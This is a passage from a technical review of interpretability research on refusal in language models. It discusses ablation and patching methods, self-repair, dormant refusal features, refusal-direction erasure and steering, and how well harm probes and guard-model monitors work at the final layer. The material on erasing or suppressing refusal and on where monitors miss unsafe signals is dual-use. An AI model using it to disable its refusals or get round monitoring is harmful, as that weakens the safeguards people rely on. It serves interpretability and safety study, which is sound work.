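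If we replace *B* with a counterweight that always subtracts 0.75 from the refuse-minus-comply difference for each unit of *R*, the worked example can show why the distinction matters.

| Strength of *H* | Difference with the backup | Difference with the counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.70 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.25 |

Removing *H* lowers the output by 2.9 in both versions, so a normal ablation can't distinguish them. Halving *H* lowers it by 2.2 with the backup but only 1.45 with the counterweight. On the untouched run, direct logit attribution gives −2.25 for the counterweight and zero for the backup. The gradient is also exact for the counterweight because every response is linear. If most self-repair works like the counterweight, attribution patching and attribution graphs should miss it less often than the backup example suggests.

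On this account, an ablation also applies a dose. Researchers may set a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt, but in each case the dose depends on the data and differs from prompt to prompt. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of self-repair in the same model because they unknowingly used different doses.

So far the evidence covers one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and the names task in GPT-2 small. In the names task, seven of ten heads fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights were linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to other units may be unusual. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. One likely reason is that swapping a neuron's value for its value on a nearly identical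 statement does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

Even the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled backups in GPT-2 small seem to be a mixed group. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were working. Another lowered the right name's lead by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 with the main heads disabled, so it seems to counteract the main heads when they are working.

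### The value that replaces a component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared two kinds of patching that researchers often treat as interchangeable. One starts from the normal prompt and gives a component its value from an altered prompt, while the other starts from the altered prompt and restores the component's normal value. The results differ whenever a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Restoring the main name-copying head in GPT-2 small raised the correct name's lead by 2.58, but corrupting it lowered the lead by only 0.29.

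How much the two methods disagree depends on the altered prompt. When the researchers changed one word from singular to plural in a grammar task, the methods ranked attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When they replaced the names in the Mary and John task with three unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They proved that the gap between the methods is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and that its upper limit grows with the distance between the two prompts' activations. Pairing a request to make a bomb with a request for a cake recipe should therefore give less stable results than pairing it with a request to detect a bomb.

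Tests of whole circuits have the same problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the names circuit by ablating every component outside it. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour less well when the replacement values came from individual prompts than when they were averages. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the model's behaviour must hold when a supposedly irrelevant unit is set to any value it took during pretraining. In early results, this test was much harder to pass than one using averages.

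The choice of replacement value also affects results in research on refusal. Across four chat models, *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two replacement values identified largely different sets of attention heads as important for safety. Erasing the refusal direction also involves choosing a value, since it sets the activation along that direction to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the model may not be able to use the resulting state. In one recurrent language model, the erasure produced nonsense, which someone counting only refusals could mistake for a successful removal of refusal.

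### Dormant refusal features

Prakash and colleagues found something like the backup *B* among refusal features. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for sparse features that, when ablated together, made the model comply with a harmful request. In Llama, 77 of the 110 selected features were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma.

The models complied with fewer of the 861 requests when inactive features were left out of the ablation, even though setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing. The number fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The best explanation is that ablating the active features activated some of the inactive ones, which then helped preserve the refusal. When the same number of random active features were ablated instead, the models complied with almost none of the requests.

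Removing only the early features therefore understates how much refusal normally depends on them. The late features could also look irrelevant, because ablating them alone has no effect.

But in Llama, 74% of the dormant features that mattered became active on fixed tokens of the chat format after the ablation, and about 97% of these did so on the marker that opens the text. Activations on a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the user's request cannot affect activations on the opening marker. Features that become active there must be responding to the ablation itself. A jailbreak changes only later text, so it could never activate them at that position.

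The dormant features may still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to the first one. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened dormant features on Gemma's opening marker, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and when they strengthened them further, it refused to discuss the subject. In Llama the results were less clear, and about 31% of the dormant features had descriptions involving punctuation or programming. These features are good evidence that an ablation can trigger compensation, but they give little support to the idea that the model has a reserve system for recognising harm.

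It is also uncertain whether these features are switches or counterweights. A sparse autoencoder sets a feature to zero until its input passes a threshold, so a gradual change in the model could look like a feature suddenly switching on. Researchers could help settle this by ablating the early features by a quarter, a half and three-quarters, and recording the underlying activations as well as the features.

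### Results that hold under several methods

The third view is right that exact percentages depend on how they are measured, but some claims about routes do not. A harm feature on an earlier token has no direct effect on the next word, whatever replacement value or output measure a researcher picks. Some causal links also appear however researchers test them.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports one such test on six models, using attention heads that detect harm and later heads that write along the refusal direction. Replacing the detection heads' output on a harmful prompt with their output on a neutral prompt lowered the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse swap raised it. In five of the models, the first swap accounted for 20 to 35% of the gap between harmful and neutral prompts, and the second for 39 to 71%. Both swaps therefore show a link from detection to refusal, but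 its estimated strength is roughly twice as high with the second. In the sixth model, Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%, so this route may not be common to all models.

The attention swaps by Weng and colleagues also generally raised the preference for refusing on harmless prompts and lowered it on harmful ones. The MLP layer in the same block responded comparatively little, so the effect probably builds up over several later layers.

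Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction everywhere at once, so if a later component had written the direction back, that output would have been erased too. This protects their finding from one kind of self-repair and makes it harder to dismiss than the result of a normal ablation.

The simplest way to make a claim that a feature acts directly or indirectly more convincing is to repeat the experiment with several replacement values, including an average and a value from a closely matched harmless prompt, and at several strengths. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero, which disturbs the length of the residual stream vector most, or freezing the rescaling. If a harm feature's effect is mostly indirect in all of these tests, the choice of value is unlikely to be the reason.

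The second check is path patching, which can produce a different result from full ablation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the retrieval heads completely, the backup heads contributed more. When they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to certain later backup heads, those heads hardly changed. At least part of what triggers them must therefore arrive by another path, whereas full ablation alone would have suggested a direct connection.

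The third check, joint ablation, is used to find backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of ablating each attention head in GPT-2 small before and after removing the model's three main name-copying heads, then ranked the heads by how much that effect grew. The ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight documented backups, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage the removal does.

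Gong and colleagues also held the documented backups at their original outputs while the main heads were missing. This caused a further loss of 0.57 logits, which confirms that the backups had been compensating. Freezing the rescaling raised the ranking score to 0.98. The method is less proven outside this well-studied circuit. In 12 further tests, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with direct measurements of repair.

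A looser claim is often easier to establish than an exact figure. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied GPT-2 models that differed only in their random training seed. The smallest set of heads that could carry the answer on the names task contained two heads in some models and three in others, and the number could change with the threshold for success. But a claim such as "some set of at most three heads is enough" can be tested with a known error rate. The researchers confirmed 220 of 223 such claims about circuits in seven chat models, as well as one about a refusal mechanism.

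For safety features, a comparable claim would be that at least half of a harm feature's effect on refusal passes through later features, for every reasonable replacement value. Yeo and colleagues' experiment, in which they froze the refusal features while suppressing the harm features, could be adapted to test this. Repeating it with matched harmless values, measuring effects in logits, and also freezing any dormant refusal features would show whether the difference they found between Llama and Gemma comes from the models or the method.

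## Does a feature's direct effect predict whether it matters?

Researchers often use direct effects to choose which components to study, because one run of the model gives the direct effect of every component. This works only if a component's direct effect predicts its total effect well. It predicts poorly in the worked example with the backup, where *R* has 15 times the direct effect of *H*, but removing either one lowers the refuse-minus-comply difference by about 3.

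The three views lead to different predictions about real models. If safety features act mainly through later features, ranking features by direct effect should identify the refusal features but miss the harm features that activate them. If late layers write the decision directly, ablating the top-ranked features should change the outcome, while ablating features far down the list should seldom matter. If the split between direct and indirect effects depends on how researchers measure it, the match between direct and total effects should change with the replacement value and the output measure, even for the same features in the same model.

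A simple correlation between direct and total effects can't be used to tell which view is right, because the total includes the direct effect. If the direct and indirect effects in a group of features were uncorrelated and had the same standard deviation, the correlation between direct and total effects would still be 0.71. If the indirect effects had twice the standard deviation, it would be 0.45. With the rescaling frozen, it is 1 in the last MLP layer, where every effect is direct. A study that pools features from every layer will therefore probably find some correlation whichever view is right.

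### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) made an early comparison of the two measures in a large model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. The researchers measured how much each component directly raised the logit of the correct answer's letter relative to the average logit of the four answer letters. Over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive direct effect.

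The researchers measured the total effect of each of these components by replacing its activations on one question with its activations on another and recording how far the logits moved towards the second question's letter. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had total effects well below their direct effects. The researchers suspected that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but they did not test this. They also listed the frozen rescaling and the mixing of two prompts as possible causes.

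One head in layer 24, by contrast, had a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It moves information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where later heads use it to select the matching letter. One of those later heads, in layer 40, had the largest direct effect of any head. Direct attribution therefore ranked the layer 40 head, which copies out the letter, above the layer 24 head, which supplies the information for choosing it.

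The study probably understates the mismatch, because the researchers compared the two measures only for components that already had large direct effects. The layer-24 head was included because it also happened to have a fairly large direct effect. When the researchers traced the circuit backwards from the letter-selecting heads, they found many early and middle MLP layers that write information at the positions of the letters A to D, where they can have no direct effect on the answer.

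Replacing all 45 components at once recovered most of the model's accuracy. But this should happen no matter where the model worked out the answer, as with the transplant of a safe model's final-layer state.

### A default "No" and the features that suppress it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) contains the most detailed comparison of direct effect with causal importance. It examines a model's reports about its own internal state, so it provides only indirect evidence about safety features. But the circuit it describes resembles the one that many researchers propose for refusal, in which a few late features promote a fixed kind of reply and many earlier features control how active those late features are.

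The researchers told Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google, that they could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. Then they asked whether it detected one. To inject the thought of bread, for example, they took the model's activation on "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words, and added four times the result to the residual stream at layer 37. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injected thought in about 38% of the trials that had one and in none of the trials that didn't.

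The researchers used transcoders to list the active features in the layers after the injection. They calculated each feature's direct contribution to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits at the end of the prompt. They called the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No" *gates*. The gates are typically most active when there is no injection, and a strong injection suppresses them.

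To test these features, the researchers injected a thought as before but reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. This made the gates more active again, and the model detected far fewer injections. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made no measurable difference. The researchers also copied the features' values from a run with an injection into a run without one.

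| Features changed | Number | Detection when reset | Detection when copied into a run without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote "No" most | 200 | 39.5% → 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
| Promote "Yes" most | 200 | no clear change | near zero |
| Earlier features that suppress the gates | about 441,000 | 38.6% → 13.8% | about 10.5% |

Direct attribution therefore found the gates, which matter a great deal, and a supporter of the late-decision view could fairly cite this result. But the method ranked just as highly 200 features whose removal changed nothing. The researchers did not establish why. Later features may offset the push of these 200 towards "Yes", or their push may be small compared with that of the gates.

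The ranking also didn't show what controls the gates. To find out, the researchers searched for features that became more active as the injection got stronger and whose output directions would suppress the top gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these *evidence carriers*, mostly in the layers just after the injection, while the gates were in layers 45 to 61. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geology for the concept "granite", and others to things like interjections in informal text.

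When the researchers ablated all the evidence carriers for the most important gate, its activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 in six example concepts. Ablating features with only weak links to the gate left its activity almost unchanged, so the carriers probably do suppress the gate, and the increase wasn't just a response to any large disturbance.

Resetting the gates lowers detection by 29 percentage points, and ablating the carriers lowers it by 25. These drops overlap, since their sum exceeds the starting detection rate of 39.5%. One would expect this overlap if the carriers work largely through the gates.

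Measuring the total effect of one feature at a time would not have found the carriers either, because each contributes almost nothing alone. Ablating the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. If harm recognition is spread out in the same way, researchers could wrongly conclude that no early feature matters for refusal, when thousands of them together determine whether the model refuses.

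The replacement value matters here too. The gates push the model towards "No", so setting them to zero instead of resetting them would remove whatever push remained, which might well raise detection. Two researchers who both reported that they had "ablated the gates" could therefore get opposite results.

The researchers also worked out a score that combines two questions: whether a feature responds to the injection, and whether the output responds to the feature. For a small change in the strength of the injection,

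effect through a feature = (change in the feature per unit of injection) × (change in the output per unit of the feature).

Adding this up over all the features in the residual stream at one layer, plus the autoencoder's errors, gives the whole effect of the injection. For larger changes, they averaged over a range of strengths, as in integrated gradients. A feature that responds strongly to the injection can still score near zero if later layers filter out what it writes, as can a feature that strongly influences the answer but is just as active without the injection. Direct logit attribution measures only part of a feature's influence on the answer. The top gate, in layer 45, also scored highly on the combined measure.

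These findings may not apply to refusal. When the researchers erased the refusal direction and used a weaker injection, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse apparently also makes it more likely to deny detecting an injection. But the gates still responded to injections in much the same way after the erasure, so they are not refusal features themselves. Most of the evidence also comes from a single model, in a situation that would never arise in ordinary use.

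### Where a refusal direction has its effect

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how adding or subtracting a refusal direction changes the replies of three models. They calculated the direction as a difference of means in the middle of each model, then used edge attribution patching with averaged gradients to score every connection between later components. The smallest circuit they found that reproduced 85% of the effect contained around a tenth of the connections.

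| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections from the changed layer onwards | 8,790 | 124,441 | 195,865 |
| Share of these that end at the output | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Share of the circuit that ends at the output | 10.2% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Share of the circuit's strongest connections that ends at the output | 34% of 100 | 7.8% of 1,000 | 14.2% of 1,500 |

These figures make the direct route's part look modest in Gemma and small in the other two models because few connections lead to the output. Gemma has only 100 such connections, and its circuit of 900 contains about 92 of them. Qwen's circuit contains about 94% of those available. Connections to the output are therefore far more common among the important ones than chance would predict.

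Neither reading of the table gives the direct effect of the refusal direction. Of the 100 connections to the output in Gemma, only one runs straight from the changed residual stream. The other 99 start at a later attention head or MLP layer, so each is the last step of an indirect route, in which the refusal direction changes a later component and that component changes the logits. Among Gemma's 100 strongest connections, 24 start at the changed stream, and at least 23 of those must lead to later components because only one can go straight to the output.

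Cheng and colleagues also ran the models while preventing one kind of component from responding to the direction. They tested harmless requests, where adding the direction normally makes the models refuse, and harmful requests, where subtracting it normally stops them from refusing. The table shows how many percentage points the direction's success rate fell, averaged over both sets of requests.

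| What no longer responds | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention values, to any change | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64 |
| Attention values, to the direction itself | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47 |
| MLP layers, to the direction itself | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45 |
| Attention patterns | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

Attention values are what heads copy between tokens, and attention patterns are the weights heads give to each token. The intervention in the first row blocks all of the direction's effects on the values, including those through earlier components. The interventions in the second and third rows remove only what the values or MLP layers read from the direction itself.

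Losses of 45 points or more are good evidence that the direction works largely through later components, because none of these changes would matter much if the direct effect on the logits were enough to produce a refusal. The rows overlap, so the losses can't be added up to give an indirect share. Measuring the direct share would take one more experiment, in which every later component keeps its original value and only the output receives the direction.

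The small loss in the last row contrasts with the multiple-choice experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a refusal feature worked by changing where heads attended. Choosing between two options depends on attending to the right one, but refusing an ordinary request may not require a change in attention. The small loss also suggests that attribution graphs miss little of a refusal direction's effect by freezing attention. Harm features on the words of a request could still behave differently.

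The clearest mismatch between direct effect and importance involves a direction that Cheng and colleagues trained for Gemma instead of calculating from averages. Adding this direction made the model refuse 97% of harmless requests. But when they multiplied it by the output matrix to see which words it promoted, the top words had nothing to do with refusal and included "disambiguazione" (Italian for "disambiguation") and "httphttps". The direction produced meaningful words only after they passed it through the value and output weights of particular attention heads. One head in layer 16 turned it into a vector that promoted "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety".

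Someone who saw only the first list of words would probably have dismissed the direction as noise. But a list of top words is a rough guide to direct effects, because a direction could raise the logit of "I" by a useful amount without "I" appearing near the top. Cheng and colleagues tested each model at only one layer, so the balance between direct and indirect effects may be different for directions added at later layers.

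### Features closer to the output

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, provide some evidence that features near the output do not influence refusal more strongly than earlier ones, although they might be expected to if late layers write the decision. The researchers selected sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept those that changed the model's output when set to a fixed strength. They then increased each feature in steps until the refusal rate on 100 prompts rose by at least ten percentage points.

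In Gemma 2 9B, 2 of 75 features failed to reach this threshold at layer 20, about halfway through the model, and 46 of 100 failed at layer 36. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the failure rate rose from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22. No features failed in Llama 3.1 8B, but the average strength required was slightly higher at layer 23 than at layer 15.

Part of this difference may arise because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a vector of fixed length has less effect in a late layer. The late features still mattered, since refusals fell substantially when Khan and colleagues took the features that had failed to cause them and pushed hard in the opposite direction. Their keyword test also caught only 57.5% of refusals. Still, the results suggest that a feature isn't especially effective at causing refusals just because it is close to the output.

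*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives better support for judging features by their effect on the model's output. It computes two scores from the words that a feature directly promotes. The input score measures whether those words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures whether they match what the model writes when a researcher strengthens the feature. Features with high output scores steered the model much more effectively, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant.

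This is a useful warning against judging a feature by the text that activates it. But the output score already includes the feature's effect on what the model writes, so it should be expected to predict such effects. Its success in doing so doesn't show that a feature's direct effect on the logits would be enough to identify the important features.

### The missing matched comparison

The fair test described earlier compares safety features with ordinary ones at the same depth because depth alone can greatly change a feature's effect, and not always in the same direction. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports ablations at every layer of two models. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects grew with depth, with a rank correlation of 0.81. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most statistically significant effect was at layer 1, where ablation lowered the logit by an average of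 1.8, about twice as much as in any of the next 14 layers. Comparing early harm features with late refusal features could therefore give opposite results in the two models for reasons unrelated to safety.

No study seems to have compared the direct and total effects of safety features with those of ordinary features matched for depth. The closest is probably a study of attention heads by Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that models often refuse in open-ended form but almost never refuse in multiple-choice form. They ranked heads by their direct contribution to the logits of the answer letters, then ablated the top ten on held-out questions.

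In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusing word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers barely changed either probability. So direct effect predicted importance here, even with depth held constant. The result was weaker in Qwen3 8B.

Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that selecting an answer competes with refusal, but this may be true only in the sense that probabilities have to add up to 1. If the four letters already held nearly all the probability, lowering their logits by about two would raise the probability of a refusing word from 0.0075 to 0.05 without affecting refusal itself. The logit of the refusing word would show whether anything else happened.

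The model's refusal signal was also weaker on multiple-choice questions by layer 11, before the probability of the right letter rose between layers 15 and 18. At layer 11, the activations were only about a third as closely aligned with the refusal direction as on the open-ended versions. If the ablated heads come after layer 11, they can't have caused that difference. The ranking is also an imperfect measure of direct effect, because the researchers rescaled each head's output separately. A head that writes a small vector towards the answer letters can therefore score as highly as one that writes a large vector in the same direction.

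*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) shows one way to choose controls when testing features that help models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Each control group had the same number of features as the selected group, with similar activation frequency and average strength. On one task, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while accuracy averaged 93.6% when the control groups were ablated instead. Matching on strength is important for safety features because ablating a strongly active feature can have a large effect just because there is more of it to remove.

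*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds a test on a second, unrelated task. In GPT-2 small, ablating five heads chosen for their role in copying repeated text had larger effects on held-out data than ablating random heads or heads matched by layer. But the evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was not robust. An ablation that stops a model refusing could also damage a more general ability, so a study of safety features should check how well the model still handles ordinary text.

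A researcher could run a matched study of refusal using 50 harm features from a middle layer, all active on the last token of the prompt. The researcher would match each one with 20 ordinary features from the same layer and position that activate about as often and as strongly. Ablating all 1,050 features on 50 prompts each would take 52,500 runs, which is practical for a small open model.

If safety features work through later features, harm features should have larger indirect effects than ordinary features with similar direct effects. If the two groups have similar indirect effects, the small direct effects of harm features probably just result from their depth. Running the same comparison on refusal features in a late layer would test the opposing view, which predicts unusually large direct effects there. Repeating both comparisons with a second replacement value would show whether the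 results depend on the method.

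## Is the harm signal still readable at the final layer?

How much a monitor at the last layer misses depends on whether the harm signal is still readable there. If it is, a monitor that reads the whole final vector loses little, no matter how indirectly the signal leads to refusal. Researchers can measure the loss by fitting a probe at every layer and comparing the last layer's probe with the best one.

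### What the final vector has to keep

Some of the harm signal is likely to be lost by the final layer, because no attention layer reads the last block's output. The final vector at each position is used only to score the next token, so training doesn't reward keeping other information there. Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions in the form of a film script, and the model has begun to write it. The next token may be a character's name whether or not the scene involves a bomb, so the final vector at that point doesn't need to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, the final vector at "bomb" in the request is used only to predict the next token, while the reply draws on what earlier layers stored at that position.

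But training doesn't put much pressure on the model to erase information it no longer uses, either. A harm signal at the last layer doesn't hurt predictions if its direction barely changes the scores of the likely words, and erasing it would require a component. The residual stream also has room for the signal, since it has 2,560 dimensions in Qwen3-4B and choosing between a few plausible next words takes very few of them.

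Even the output contains more information than the chosen word. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so someone with every logit at full precision could normally solve for the rescaled final vector. A monitor that uses only a few logits loses most of this information.

A signal can also become hard to read without disappearing. Suppose harmful prompts score on average 4 higher than harmless ones along the harm direction, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The last column below shows how often a probe along that direction would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

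| What later layers do along the harm direction | Gap between groups | Standard deviation | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Shrink everything to a quarter | 1 | 0.25 | 99.8% |
| Add unrelated variation | 4 | 1.41 | 97.7% |
| Shrink everything, then add the same variation | 1 | 1.03 | 75% |

Partial erasure alone does not reduce the probe's accuracy, because the gap between the classes and the spread within them shrink together. Accuracy falls when later layers also write unrelated information along the same direction. A real probe can also use every other dimension, so it would probably lose less accuracy than a probe limited to this direction.

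At the start of a reply, the final vector must carry some information related to harm, because the next token depends on whether the model will refuse. If a model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts in a test set, a probe at the last layer can score well by detecting only the refusal, so its accuracy is weak evidence that a separate harm signal remains.

### Probe accuracy by layer

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, fitted a linear probe to each layer of Qwen3-4B, using the average activation over all the tokens in a text. They trained and tested the probes on seven standard datasets of harmful and safe prompts and replies. They scored them with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives harmful and safe texts equal weight. Scores peaked at around 79% in the middle layers and were lower at the last layer.

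A classifier that combined selected activations from every layer reached 86.7%, about eight points above the single-layer probes. Jiao and colleagues attribute the gain to combining layers, but the combined classifier was also a small neural network that could learn nonlinear rules, which may explain part of the gain.

However, the same study contains good evidence that harm information can reach the last layer when the next word depends on it. Qwen3Guard, a version of the same model trained to state whether a text is safe, gives its verdict from the last layer. It scored 83.4%, more than any single-layer probe on the ordinary model.

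*Agent Safety From Within* tested probes of Qwen3-4B on records of AI agents using tools. The records came from six benchmarks and covered both openly harmful content and unsafe actions. The probe's average test score fell from 80.9 at layer 22 to 79.0 at the last layer. That drop is about as large as the score's margin of error, although comparing two layers on the same records should be more precise than that. A classifier that combined layers up to 22 scored 85.3, and adding the 14 later layers raised this only to 86.2.

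Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found an even smaller gap in Llama 3.1 8B. Probe accuracy was 82.3% at layer 27 and 81.8% at the last layer. The test used 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and harmless text, and scored each probe on a dataset not used to train it. No layer was best on every dataset.

Token position was one of two choices that mattered far more than the layer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the last-layer probe was right 43% of the time at the end of the user's message and 65% of the time on the last token before the reply. On llmail, another dataset, it did better at the end of the message (71%) than just before the reply (29%). Someone who compared two layers at a badly chosen position could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of depth.

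Probe performance also depended on whether the probe had seen similar data. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on test prompts from the same sources as its training prompts, and 0.912 with each dataset held out. In *Agent Safety From Within*, holding out each benchmark lowered the Qwen3-4B probe's average score from 80.7 to 62.6, a drop about ten times as large as that from moving the probe to the last layer.

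Other papers also report that the signal peaks before the final layer. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) places its probes about two-thirds of the way through three open models because malicious and harmless prompts are easiest to separate there. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studies fine-tuned models that behave harmfully. Its probes for harmful behaviour had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95, which peaked around layers 32 to 48 and declined slightly in the last layers. The AUROCs of its probes for the models' self-assessments stayed above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. The size of any loss therefore depends on what the probe is trained to detect, even in the same models.

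It is also unclear how much these probes detect harm itself rather than a prompt's topic and tone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A model may need to keep information about topic and tone until the last layer to choose its next word. If a probe relies on that information, it could stay accurate there even when a finer judgement about harm has weakened.

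### Signals that fade before the output

The largest reported loss concerns a different kind of signal, based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the output matrix to the residual stream at eight depths and computed the entropy of the prediction at every token of the prompt. They then checked whether entropy tended to rise or fall as the prompt went on.

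One of their measures was Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of tokens:

τ = (pairs where entropy rises − pairs where it falls) / all pairs.

For a prompt with entropies of 5, 4, 2 and 3, entropy rises in one pair and falls in five, so τ is −4/6, or about −0.67. Entropy fell more consistently on harmful prompts than on harmless ones in Llama and Qwen, but rose more consistently on them in Gemma. The table shows how well τ separated the two groups, as an average AUROC over six pairs of datasets.

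| Model | About 69% of the way through | Last layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.798 | 0.718 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.796 | 0.458 | 0.338 |

The signal was strongest in layers about 50 to 85% of the way through the model. At the last layer it had vanished in Gemma but was nearly intact in Qwen. Average entropy, by contrast, was most informative at the last layer. Nikolenko and colleagues suggest that the final layer suppresses or reorganises the structure that distinguishes jailbreaks. They may be right, but the method reduces each token's vector to a single number, which can stop being useful while the rest of the vector still separates the prompts.

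The trend may also measure something other than harm. A related score, the share of steps on which entropy moves in the expected direction, had AUROCs of 0.941, 0.941 and 0.759 in Llama, Qwen and Gemma when the harmless prompts were ordinary ones. With harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the AUROCs fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. A value below 0.5 means the score usually ranked the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful, so its disappearance at the last layer is weak evidence that a model's recognition of harm fades there.

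The tool-use experiments in *Agent Safety From Within* provide a cleaner case. They use 180 pairs of agent records. Within each pair, the messages and final action are identical, and only the description of the tool the agent called differs. In one pair, the agent passes a user's password to a login tool. The tool's description in the safe version names and explains the "username" and "password" fields, while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without explanation.

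The researchers counted a pair as correctly ranked when the unsafe record got the higher score. Inside three guard models, a direction fitted to other pairs ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly at its best layer. The guards' own outputs, measured as the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", did no better than chance. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the readout in Qwen3-4B ranked 54% of those pairs correctly, which is close to chance, so it wasn't just detecting a badly documented tool. However, the benchmark's "unsafe" labels were based on risk, and nobody had observed the tool calls go wrong.

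The last layer may still have held the distinction despite this result, because the output score depends on only one direction in the final vector. The researchers found that this direction aligned with the difference between harmful and safe content much better than a random direction would, but hardly at all with the difference between safe and unsafe tool use. A probe on the same vector could still have found the tool-use difference. The guards' training had presumably connected only the content difference to their verdict.

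The nearest evidence from a large commercial model concerns words the model might say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens to read the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the stream would change the final vector at the same token and at later ones, then averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying this average by the output matrix gives each word a score for how strongly the current activation disposes the model to say it, now or later.

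From about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end, the top words in the readout often named abstract ideas that were in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, words about a prompt injection appeared as the model processed suspicious search results. These ideas tended to persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the predicted next token, and the persistence fell back towards chance.

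The lens's switch from abstract ideas to next-token predictions is partly a result of the method. No later layer can carry the last layer's output to a later token, so the lens must become ordinary next-token prediction there. The switch shows that abstract ideas no longer dominate the readout, but a probe might still find them. Even in the middle layers, the words picked out by the lens accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

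Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, used the same lens to look for dangerous ideas behind refusals. They trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models that refused almost all harmful requests. One model in each pair received only safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers before the same safety training. At four points in each refusal, the researchers listed the 20 top-scoring words and counted those that named a harmful goal or a means to it.

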